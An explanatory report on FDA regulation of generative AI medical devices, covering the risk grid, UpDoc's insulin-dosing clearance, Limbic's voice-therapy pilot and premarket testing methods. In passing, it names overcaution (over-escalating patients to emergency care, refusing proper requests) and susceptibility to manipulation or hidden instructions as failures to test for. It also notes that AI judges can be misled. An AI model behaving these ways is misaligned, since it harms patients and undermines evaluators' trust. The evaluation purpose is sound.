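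For a PMA, the company would have to show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness with evidence about the chatbot itself, and could not rely on the record of an older insulin product. That evidence would probably include a substantial clinical study. A competitor could not use the approved chatbot as a predicate for a 510(k), because the chatbot would remain in class III and a predicate must be a device that does not require premarket approval.

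A PMA would not solve the problems that had kept the chatbot out of the other pathways. Reviewers would still have to know what the product is for, which questions it will answer and how much its doses vary. A trial could show that patients did well on average without showing what happens when someone phrases a request unusually. More evidence would help, but a company that cannot define its product for a De Novo request will also have trouble defining it for a PMA.

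Every new type of device already starts in class III, so the presumption that Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen wanted for some generative devices would mainly make it harder for a company to move its product into class II.

### How the FDA's two-axis grid would rate the chatbot

The grid in the August 2026 discussion paper instead rates risk by what a software function does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the FDA's names and examples for the four activity levels. A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event is informational and non-directive, while a strong recommendation to seek emergency care is informational and action-directing. Assigning a diagnosis or prescribing a drug is action-taking, and is either supervised by a health care professional or fully autonomous.

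The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. The FDA's examples, which Innolitics reproduces, show that the two axes can pull apart:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives advice | Use hydrocortisone on poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care; how to adjust basal insulin |
| Software takes action | Prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Start orders for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke |

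The insulin chatbot is therefore close to one of the FDA's own examples. It belongs toward the severe end of the consequences axis, and at the action-directing level because the patient decides whether to inject the new dose. If it sent the dose straight to an insulin pump, it would move further along the activity axis and fall outside the existing class II type, whose special controls exclude devices intended for automated insulin dosing.

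The chatbot could rate higher on the consequences axis because of who uses it. The FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. It raises a similar concern about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency links this reasoning to the independent-review condition for decision support, although the two frameworks do not match exactly.

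The FDA is also considering a higher rating for measurements, signal processing and laboratory-type tests, because users might act on results they can't check. For example, if the insulin chatbot only estimated a user's average glucose, without recommending any action, the user might still rely on that estimate to choose a dose.

#### Advice that avoids the word "should"

The company could not make the chatbot count as less directive just by changing its wording. The FDA describes directiveness as a continuum and is considering judging it by substance. Hall Render reports that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend", "should" or "consider". Suppose the chatbot tells a user that people with overnight readings like theirs usually add two units. Most users would take that as an instruction, even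 though it isn't phrased as one. Adding "talk to your doctor" might not make it less directive in the FDA's view.

A conversation can also move from general education to advice on a personal dose, even if each reply seems to follow naturally from the last. A user might ask what basal insulin does, then mention high readings each morning, then ask what other people do about them. The FDA is considering assessing such products across realistic conversations. That makes sense for the insulin chatbot, because a reviewer who looked only at its first answers would place it too low.

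The company might respond by making the chatbot so cautious that it sends anyone with an unusual reading to an emergency department. The FDA counts this as a possible harm too. Under-escalation, or failing to send someone for help, can delay needed care, while over-escalation can lead to unnecessary care, burden health services, make patients anxious and reduce their trust over time. The loss of trust could be dangerous with insulin, since a user who has had several false alarms may ignore a warning about severe hypoglycemia.

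### Does a place on the grid predict a device's class?

Covington finds it unclear how the grid would map onto classes I, II and III. The FDA says that testing and monitoring could increase with a device's risk, but not how much it would expect in each part of the grid. Covington also notes that the agency has used a similar idea before, in draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs.

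The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) writes that the chart by design "does not establish device status, risk classification, or binding evidentiary requirements", but thinks it probably gives some insight into the FDA's current thinking about classification. Innolitics goes further and tells companies that their intended-use statements now have to convey how independently a function acts and how bad a wrong answer would be. A discussion paper cannot impose that requirement, and Innolitics advertises a service that places clients' products on the chart. Its advice may still help companies prepare for a meeting with the FDA.

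Insulin software shows why a simple mapping would fail. Advice on basal insulin sits high on the grid, yet the FDA regulates software that recommends insulin changes as class II and reviews it through 510(k)s. The potential harm is severe, but the FDA knew enough to write controls for it. The grid doesn't measure whether the FDA has that knowledge, which is central to the difference between class II and class III.

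The grid would not identify the pathway either. A function's position on it depends on what the function does, not on whether it uses a language model, so a conventional calculator and the generative chatbot would be in the same place if they gave the same advice to the same patients. Yet the calculator could probably go through a 510(k), while the chatbot might have to go through De Novo because its technology raises different questions.

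#### The comparison with ISO 14971

Lenz relates the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard that device makers already use to manage risk. The standard combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. Lenz sees the consequences axis as severity and the activity axis as a counterpart to probability. As software moves toward full autonomy, people oversee it less, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

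The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. In an invented example, two systems change insulin doses. One acts under supervision and makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 50 changes, but clinicians catch nine out of ten of those errors, so patients receive a dangerous dose in 1 of every 500 changes. The other acts alone and makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 changes. The autonomous system rates as riskier on the activity axis, though it exposes patients to dangerous doses half as often. That may be acceptable if the FDA wants to use the grid to decide how much evidence to ask for before anyone knows the error rate, but the grid cannot replace the maker's own risk analysis.

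Another gap in Lenz's comparison is that the insulin chatbot gets less oversight than its place on the activity axis implies. The comparison assumes that oversight falls steadily along that axis. The chatbot only gives advice, so it ranks below a system that changes doses under a clinician's supervision, but the only person checking its advice is a patient, who may not recognize a bad dose. The FDA could correct for this by moving patient-facing functions up the consequences axis, though an overdose is equally serious in both cases and only the chance that someone will prevent it differs.

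#### The Chamber's objections

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis grid but doesn't want it to become a "de facto new classification system" or an automatic trigger for a particular pathway. It wants the grid to guide risk management and the amount of evidence, and existing law to determine class, predicates and pathways. The Chamber is right about the law, because the statute sets the criteria for each class and the FDA cannot replace them with a grid in a discussion paper. The agency could still use the grid informally when it decides what special controls a De Novo device needs, which the Chamber's position would allow.

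The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It wants the consequences axis to account for how an output leads to clinical action, including how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. By that measure, a tool that gathers information for a future appointment presents much less risk than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is sensible, but it would not lower the insulin chatbot's risk, because the chatbot recommends immediate medication changes without anyone reviewing them first.

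The Chamber's most practical complaint is that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on the axes. It accepts that a disclaimer does not make advice less directive, but it wants the FDA to explain what does, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. Otherwise, companies could describe similar chatbots differently, and reviewers could disagree about where to place them.

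The Chamber also fears that a small difference in how someone describes a device could lead to very different requirements. The FDA has drawn risk as a gradient, so this would happen only if the agency attached fixed requirements to separate regions of the grid. Companies would then have a reason to design their products around the boundaries. The maker of the insulin chatbot, for example, might replace "add two units" with a vaguer sentence about what other patients do. Its users might inject the same dose anyway, and some would be less sure what the chatbot meant.

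## Has any generative AI device been authorized so far?

Two public statements from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In June, UpDoc (2026), a California company, announced that the FDA had cleared the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". In September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative AI-enabled device yet. The most likely explanation is that the FDA's definition of a GenAI-enabled device excludes UpDoc's product, though the spokesperson's statement doesn't confirm this.

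### What UpDoc's clearance covers

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc's app through a 510(k) (K253281) on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission. UpDoc announced an FDA clearance six months later, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautioned that the announcement might concern a newer clearance not yet in the public database. The law firms Steptoe and McGuireWoods connect the announcement to the December clearance, which is probably right.

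UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician uses a web portal to set the patient's insulin plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient uses a keypad, chat or voice to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the app gives the next dose to take. The company's announcement describes a much broader platform, with AI agents that also arrange lab orders and coordinate with care teams, but the cleared indications cover only insulin management.

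UpDoc chose Hygieia's d-Nav System as its predicate. d-Nav also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, but it has no voice or chat interface. The FDA regulates both products as drug dose calculators, under a class II regulation whose title refers to lung-function calculators, rather than as the insulin therapy adjustment type it created in 2018. Innolitics points out that this regulation lacks the detailed special controls of many newer device types. UpDoc therefore did not have to meet the special controls for the 2018 type, one of which requires the maker to describe how the device generates its recommendations.

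#### What the language model does

The clearance documents and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describe a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service", but they don't mention a language model. For other details, Innolitics relies on UpDoc's patents and on 2024 press reports that the company used GPT-4 and several Google models. In the design Innolitics considers likely, the language model turns a patient's words into structured entries, such as a glucose value and the time of the reading. A fixed protocol then calculates the dose, and the model conveys the result to the patient. The patents don't prove that the cleared version works this way.

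The public record is much clearer about the fixed part. In the 510(k) summary, UpDoc states that the software determines instructions "based solely on a treatment protocol" that the prescribing clinician defines. One adjustment cannot change the dose by more than 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The FDA also authorized a plan for later changes, all of which must preserve the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so the same entries will always produce the same dose.

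A language model could still cause a wrong dose by recording the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says their glucose was 190 at bedtime and 110 in the morning. If the model enters 190 as the morning reading, the protocol may recommend too much insulin even though its arithmetic is correct. The default limit would reduce the harm from one such mistake, since a 20-unit dose could rise by no more than 4 units. Innolitics considers this kind of error the main risk in the design, ahead of the model inventing a dose.

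#### What testing UpDoc submitted

UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and usability studies with patients and clinicians, but did no clinical testing for the 510(k). The public summaries give no figures for how often the conversational part misunderstands a patient or how well it handles different accents and phrasings. They condense a much longer submission, so the FDA may have seen such figures.

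UpDoc's announcement cites a randomized trial, led by the company's founders at Stanford, of a voice assistant for adjusting basal insulin. The trial supports the idea of adjusting insulin by voice under a clinician's protocol, but it ended in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it cannot show how well later language models perform.

### Does the FDA's definition explain the conflict?

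In its 2024 briefing for the advisory committee, the FDA defined a GenAI-enabled device as one in which generative methods or models are "integral to the device's output or functionality". Staff explained that the generative part must play a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enable its output. UpDoc's primary function is to calculate an insulin dose, which it does with a fixed protocol. Patients can also enter everything by keypad without talking to the agent. On this reading, UpDoc contains generative AI but is not a GenAI-enabled device, so both public statements are true.

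The definition could also support the opposite answer. For a patient who uses only voice, the model supplies the numbers for the calculation and delivers the resulting instruction. UpDoc's summary lists the voice and chat interfaces among the key differences from the predicate. MedTech Dive doesn't report whether the spokesperson had considered UpDoc, so the narrow reading is an inference.

Another possibility is that the FDA cannot easily find the language models in its own records. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The FDA identifies devices for the list partly by looking for AI terms in their public summaries, but a search of those summaries for language models would miss UpDoc. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag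 products that incorporate foundation models, and it encourages companies to disclose them.

A broader definition would change the count much more. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorizations and found more than 100 devices that use AI to generate data, though none at that time involved a large language model. Some of those devices might count as generative if creating new data were enough, so the spokesperson's "none" makes sense only if the FDA is using a narrower definition.

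The September statement also does not cover decisions the FDA made later in the autumn. Innolitics notes that companies often announce a clearance days or weeks before it appears in the public 510(k) database, so even a current search can miss the newest products.

### Breakthrough status for AI-drafted reports

Several other generative products have FDA recognition but not authorization. A breakthrough designation is for devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It gives the company more contact with reviewers and priority review once it files. The company still needs a 510(k), De Novo or PMA before it can sell the device.

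MedTech Dive reports that a handful of generative tools have breakthrough status. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiology report. Modella AI has a tool that analyzes pathology images together with clinical data. Only UpDoc's clearance let a company sell a product, though MarketScale's *FDA clears UpDoc's LLM diabetes app, grants Aidoc breakthrough status* (2026) describes both that clearance and Aidoc's breakthrough status in its headline as clinical AI crossing "new regulatory thresholds".

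These designations show which uses the FDA thinks could be valuable enough for extra attention. The agency grants them before it has the evidence for a marketing decision, so they reveal little about whether reviewers will accept a model that writes its own findings.

### Selling without authorization under TEMPO

The FDA (2025) opened a different route with the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of patients with chronic conditions. The FDA would normally expect a device used in ACCESS to be authorized for that use, but it intends not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization, for companies it selects while they collect data on patient outcomes.

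The FDA says the pilot is open to devices that do not present a potential for serious risk to patients. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that the agency plans to accept at most ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, that the devices must support clinician-supervised outpatient care, and that patients must give enhanced consent. Participants are expected to seek marketing authorization later.

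Dexcom became the first participant in July 2026. Its program includes AI insights. Unlike the wellness tips Dexcom added to its Stelo sensor, the program has an openly medical purpose, which is to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Cadence helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, SonderMind has an app for depression and anxiety, and Limbic offers therapy through an AI voice agent.

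FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* welcomed the pilot as overdue but found it inconsistent with the FDA's long-held position that products of this kind need premarket review to assure their safety and effectiveness. The agency now seemed willing to do without that review for the companies it picks. The limits on risk and supervision address part of this criticism, but not the question of why the same device would need authorization if its maker sold it outside the pilot.

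### Limbic's voice therapist

Limbic's product, Unpacked, is the clearest example of a generative model doing the clinical work itself. Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety talk to a voice agent in scheduled 20-minute phone calls. The agent delivers cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80.

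A general-purpose language model writes the agent's replies, and other software runs before and after it. One layer screens each message for risk, estimates the patient's state of mind and builds a tightly constrained prompt. Another checks the draft reply before the patient hears it. This software limits what the model can say, but the model still conducts the conversation, whereas UpDoc's protocol calculates a single correct output.

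#### How good is the evidence?

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had given the FDA more than 100 pages of documentation, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. The most prominent published study is *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), which Harper co-authored. It randomly assigned 227 people to a live session with a licensed therapist, a standard language model, or the same model with Limbic's software around it. Then 22 clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of therapist skill, without knowing who or what had led each session.

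Limbic's agents averaged 4.5 on the scale, compared with 3.2 for the standard models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. About 74% of the AI-led sessions scored higher than 90% of the human-led sessions. The result held across four underlying models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3).

That is strong evidence that Limbic's software improves what a language model says in a therapy session, but weaker evidence that Unpacked treats depression. Each volunteer had one session, and the ratings measured the quality of the conversation, not whether the volunteer got better. The volunteers reported concerns such as low mood or worry but no risk of self-harm, so they may have been easier to help than the Medicare patients who will use the service.

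Rollwage and colleagues also analyzed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 people who used a Limbic app in ordinary life. Of those with the most exposure to the added software, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But users were not randomly assigned. Those who worked through more structured exercises may have been more motivated to begin with, and some were also seeing a human therapist.

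An earlier randomized trial of 540 adults did measure symptoms. *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (McFadyen, Habicht et al., 2024) compared another Limbic product, a generative app for self-directed CBT, with digital workbooks. People used the app 2.4 times as much, but over six weeks it was only as effective as the workbooks. The trial shows that patients can engage much more with an AI agent without recovering faster, though the result may not carry over to Unpacked, which offers more structure and supervision than that app.

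*Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical* (Giese, 2026) lists the published scores for individual safety components. The component that flags suicidal thoughts or possible abuse had an F1 score of 0.69 on a dataset of 2,626 messages. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of risky messages that a model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A score of 0.69 could mean that the component catches 95% of risky messages and 54% of its alarms are correct, or that it catches 54% and 95% of its alarms are correct, which would be far more dangerous. A reviewer cannot tell from the score alone which is closer to the truth.

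Giese, a partner at Innolitics, would place Unpacked at the limited end of the consequences axis on the FDA's risk grid because the service excludes the patients at greatest risk. That placement seems generous, since a patient can become suicidal after enrolling, and the service then depends on the risk detector and the supervising clinician to catch this.

The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices selected for TEMPO are effective for the uses in the pilot, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Limbic's selection therefore doesn't support Giese's further inference that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put the product on the market. It shows that the agency is willing to let supervised patients try the product while the company gathers data, which is a much lower bar than clearance.

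### What companies have yet to try

UpDoc shows that a product with a language model can be cleared through a 510(k), even without a clinical study, when it has a close predicate and clinical decisions follow a fixed protocol. This is consistent with the FDA staff's 2024 view that generative AI would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Staff were considering devices in which the generative part is integral, whereas UpDoc's language model doesn't calculate the dose.

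Other companies can copy this design. According to a law firm cited by DHInsights, separating the conversation from the decision-making software seems to make a product easier to validate. UpDoc's chief executive sees uses for the design in many other chronic diseases. The design should work best where clinicians already follow rules that a programmer can code, as they often do when adjusting blood pressure medication.

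Using a formula to produce the output and a language model only to relay it would not help Aidoc or Limbic much, because a radiology report has no underlying formula that could produce its findings, and in talk therapy the conversation is the treatment. If the September statement is right, no product of this kind had completed a 510(k), De Novo or PMA by then. Both UpDoc and Limbic depend on a clinician to set the plan or supervise the care, so they offer no precedent for a generative device that patients buy and use on their own.

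The first such product will probably need a De Novo, in which the FDA would have to write special controls for text or speech that a model generates. In slides for its November 2025 advisory meeting, the FDA (2025) said that new diagnostic devices for mental health may need that route, partly because few authorized products can serve as predicates. Giese expects Limbic to take this route too. Harper argues that the existing rules predate generative AI and were not written for it. The TEMPO pilot cannot show whether those rules would work for Unpacked, because it sets the premarket requirements aside, so the rules will not be tested until Limbic files for authorization.

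## How can a device with open-ended outputs be tested before sale?

Companies have a settled way to test conventional AI. Suppose a company has software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It collects 1,000 X-rays that were not used to develop the software, and radiologists set the reference answers by deciding which ones show a collapsed lung. If 100 X-rays show the condition and the software flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 855 of the other 900, its specificity is 95%. Reviewers can compare those figures with a predicate device's, or with targets that the company chose before the test.

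The method assumes that the X-rays in the test resemble those in hospitals, that each has a single right answer, and that the software would give the same result each time it analyzed the same X-ray. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can break all three assumptions. People describe the same chest pain in many different ways, and some won't mention the crucial detail until the tenth message. One clinician might want the chatbot to ask about shortness of breath, another might want it to send the person to hospital at once, and both could be right. The chatbot might also respond safely to a message one day and unsafely to the same message the next.

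Sensitivity and specificity still work for narrow parts of the chatbot's job. A company could count how often it recommends emergency care when a panel of doctors agrees that someone needs it, though that count would miss a dangerous drug dose in the same reply. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, an article on health applications of language models, says that benchmarks are easier to build for a narrow product because developers can better identify what to measure.

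### What would 3,000 clean conversations prove?

A company can't test every conversation, but it can test a sample. Suppose experts grade 3,000 test conversations and find no harmful error. If *p* is the true chance of a harmful error in any one conversation, the chance of finding none in 3,000 is (1 − *p*)^3,000. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

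(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000

So a chatbot that makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through this test without one. If people had a million conversations with it, about 1,000 would contain a harmful error. A chatbot that passes could have a far lower error rate, but the test can't show that. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 conversations without a harmful error. A single harmful error among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

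The calculation also treats the conversations as independent samples of real use. If the company wrote 100 scenarios and had a computer reword each one 30 times, the device might pass or fail all the versions of a scenario together. In the worst case, the company would have only 100 independent tests, and the limit would be about 3 in 100.

Unrealistic tests can be a bigger problem. Suppose the test conversations are all clear and polite, but 1% of real users are confused or keep arguing, and the chatbot makes a harmful error with one in five of them. That would be 2,000 harmful errors per million conversations, twice the supposed limit. The company could run another 300,000 polite tests without finding these errors.

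The result also depends on how many harmful errors the graders notice. If they notice only half, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 500 even when they find none. Testing before sale can therefore rule out common failures, but probably not rare ones in a product with millions of users. This is partly why the FDA is asking about monitoring after sale.

### What the FDA would put in the exam

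CDRH's competency-based approach would test a set of abilities instead of every possible input. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares this with medical school, which cannot test a student on every clinical situation she may meet. The first step is benchmarking. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

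| Group | Element | What a test might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | How fast the device reacts as symptoms worsen; false reassurance; sending too many people for care |
| Safety | Staying within its scope | Giving in to manipulation or hidden instructions; drifting off task in a long conversation; refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence when evidence is disputed or out of date |
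| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Useful follow-up questions; a complete list of possible diagnoses; settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
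| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, encouraging too much trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, a different order of information, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools | Keeping plans within safe limits; noticing tool errors; stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

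Several elements of the FDA's list cover failures that a count of right answers would miss. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes how a model can give a firm diagnosis, and even cite suitable sources, without indicating its confidence or the alternatives it considered. Misplaced confidence would count as a safety failure under the list. To check the robustness of the insulin chatbot described earlier, a tester might enter the same glucose readings 50 times in different words and see whether the dose changes.

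All this testing would be done on the finished product, "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use", in FDA wording quoted by Eglovitch. The software around a foundation model can change the results a great deal. It raised scores for therapist skill in the Limbic study, but it could also make a product worse, for example by retrieving an outdated guideline.

### Who grades the answers?

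Open-ended answers need graders. The FDA is considering rubrics that follow clinical guidelines or that experts have validated, with methods and pass marks fixed in advance. The graders would be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Clinicians are the obvious choice, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper by CDRH scientists, recommends safeguards such as blinding and structured checklists, and notes that experts vary even when they mark something quantitative.

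A language model can grade far more answers than people can. The FDA writes that its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics takes this to mean that the agency would accept an independent, qualified language model as a judge. That is a reasonable guess about future FDA policy, though Innolitics builds such judges for clients and has been asking the FDA since 2024 to accept them. It suggests that a company could have people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then use those to train a model to grade the rest.

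Garcia and colleagues are more cautious about AI judges. These judges can favor answers that are longer, appear in a certain position, or come from the judge's own underlying model, and an attacker can mislead them. The judge's mistakes also carry over into the device's score. The team concludes that AI judges could complement human evaluation in safety-critical uses, but not replace it.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives some support to both views. It compared an automated grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 individual judgments. The grader's F1 score, averaged across the possible verdicts, was 0.93 out of 1. Agreement was lower on whether a model had applied evidence properly, which is one of the harder things to judge in a medical answer.

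An AI judge can also have high overall agreement with human graders and still be useless as a safety check. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a harmful error, a judge that approves everything will agree with perfect human graders 99.9% of the time. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had a milder form of this problem. Its dataset for testing AI judges contains 9,217 physician scores of answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The experiments excluded one of the six clinical tasks because its scores were heavily skewed toward the top. A company that wants to use an AI judge for safety should probably test it on conversations with known harmful errors and report how many it catches.

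### From recorded cases to clinical trials

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear only with real users, so CDRH is also considering clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five forms, in rising order of rigor:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the device on inputs from past patients, adding synthetic cases where real data are scarce.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The device runs alongside live care and records its outputs, but nobody uses them to treat patients.
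3. **Standardized patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing what produced it.
5. **Prospective study.** The maker follows patients as the device is used in their care, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA writes that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case" and that the amount needed would depend on risk. Lenz considers the methods reasonable and notes that other types of device have used them.

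Testing on past records and shadow deployment suit some generative products better than others. A tool that drafts radiology reports can be tested on last year's X-rays, or run in the background while radiologists write their own reports, because its drafts don't change the images. But a chatbot's questions change what the patient says next. If the insulin chatbot asks about a missed dose and the recorded patient never discussed one, the record contains no answer. Shadow deployment has the same weakness when patients never see the chatbot's replies. Actors playing patients may offer the earliest realistic test of a whole conversation, though they work from a script and a company can hire only a limited number.

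The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow testing would produce evidence reliable enough to support a review. The difference between these two products would be a good first example.

### As good as which doctor?

If several answers are acceptable, the maker can't rely on an answer key to test the device. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA suggests comparing it either with the shared judgment of a clinician panel, which would represent accepted care, or with "a median clinician in practice". The device would pass if it did the same task at least as well as the panel or the median clinician.

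A panel would usually be the stricter test, since doctors who can discuss a case may catch what one of them would miss alone. The median clinician better represents the care people actually receive, but a device that only matches the median would still do worse than half of clinicians. The FDA also recognizes that someone has to decide whether to compare the device with generalists or specialists. A skin-lesion tool meant for family doctors may be beneficial if it beats the median family doctor, even if a dermatologist would do better.

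The comparison also depends on who uses the device. For a product that works with a clinician, the FDA might measure how well the two perform together, while for an autonomous product it might measure the device alone. These results can differ a lot. In Nina Kottler's radiology data, radiologists' edits removed most of the significant errors from AI drafts.

A device that performs as well as the average clinician may not be as safe. Its mistakes can affect more patients than one doctor's blind spot because they are repeated at every hospital that installs it. Its errors can also be much more serious than a clinician's even if they are equally frequent. Digital Health Insights adds that it is unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability when a device causes harm.

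These comparisons need many cases when errors are rare. If clinicians and the device each made a harmful error in 1% of cases, the company would need about 6,200 cases for the device and another 6,200 for the clinicians to show that the device's rate is at most half a percentage point higher. This assumes common statistical settings (80% power and a one-sided 2.5% significance level). The FDA concedes that studies of this kind "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks how companies should set sample sizes. Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the hard part. Innolitics would have an AI judge measure the error rate on a large set of cases while clinicians check a subset. This would make grading cheaper but wouldn't make the cases more realistic.

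### The academic proposals behind the idea

Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that device frameworks "are ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI in clinical practice. According to Craven's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (2026), they thought it infeasible to check every possible interaction before approval, and doubted that such checks could capture how a tool would later behave. They proposed that AI tools take certification exams, work under expert clinicians as medical residents do, and undergo retraining and recertification. The FDA or a new public-private board could run this system.

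Patel and Blumenthal go further than the FDA, because they would treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence, not a traditional medical device". Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the system they propose, and Patel's employer supplies the kind of model the system would cover. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, welcomed the shift in thinking. She told Craven that physicians' oversight alone would not be enough, because overstretched clinicians can't audit every output.

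Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI systems in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision. If it did well, it would get a license for a defined range of tasks in the setting where it was supervised, renewable every year or two. Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the licensing program with fees from developers.

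The exam is probably the weakest part of that plan. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly consider licensing-exam-style questions insufficient for judging clinical readiness, because such questions mostly test factual recall at a single point in a patient's care. Regulators would learn much more from the supervised period, and Bergman himself insists that hospitals measure results in their own patients.

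Oscar Freyer and colleagues at TU Dresden considered a wider set of options for AI agents in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, after finding that neither US nor European device rules fit them well. Regulators could immediately choose not to enforce some requirements. In the medium term, they could set up voluntary alternative pathways that rely on data from real use. In the long term, agents could be trained and qualified like medical professionals, with more autonomy as they prove themselves. This last option is the closest to the FDA's idea, but *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, a summary from the researchers' institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, reports that they thought the voluntary and adaptive pathways the most effective and realistic.

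Eric Bressman and colleagues had also argued for licensing in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). Under their proposal, a federal digital licensing board would oversee the system, while the FDA could keep its role before sale, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

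The FDA has borrowed exams, realistic practice and later rechecks from this literature, but not licensing. Under its approach, a device would still need authorization for a particular intended use, and passing a broad exam would not authorize it for medical use in general.

### Extra tests for agents

Bergman's and Freyer's teams both wrote with agentic systems in mind, and the last of the FDA's ten elements applies only to such systems. An agent may look up a patient's record, calculate a dose, order a test and book an appointment, with a language model choosing each step. Freyer and colleagues describe agents in which the model also handles errors and decides when a task is complete, so a model that makes a mistake may also fail to detect it.

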